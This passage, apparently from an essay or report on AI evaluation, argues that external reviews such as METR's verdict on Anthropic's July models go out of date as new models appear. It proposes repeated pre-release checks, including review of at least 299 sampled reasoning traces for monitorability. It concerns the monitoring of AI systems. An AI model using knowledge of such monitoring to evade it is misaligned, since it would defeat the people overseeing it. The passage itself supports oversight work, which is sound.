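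Reviews can also go out of date quickly. METR published its verdict on Anthropic's July models on 5 November, 16 weeks after the date it covered. By then Anthropic had released Claude Fable 5.1, Opus 5.5 and Sonnet 5.5. A finding that one model's traces are monitorable doesn't carry over to a model with different training or a new architecture. Evaluators with standing access could repeat a small set of checks on each new model before its release, including a review of at least 299 randomly sampled traces, and save longer investigations for models whose results had changed.
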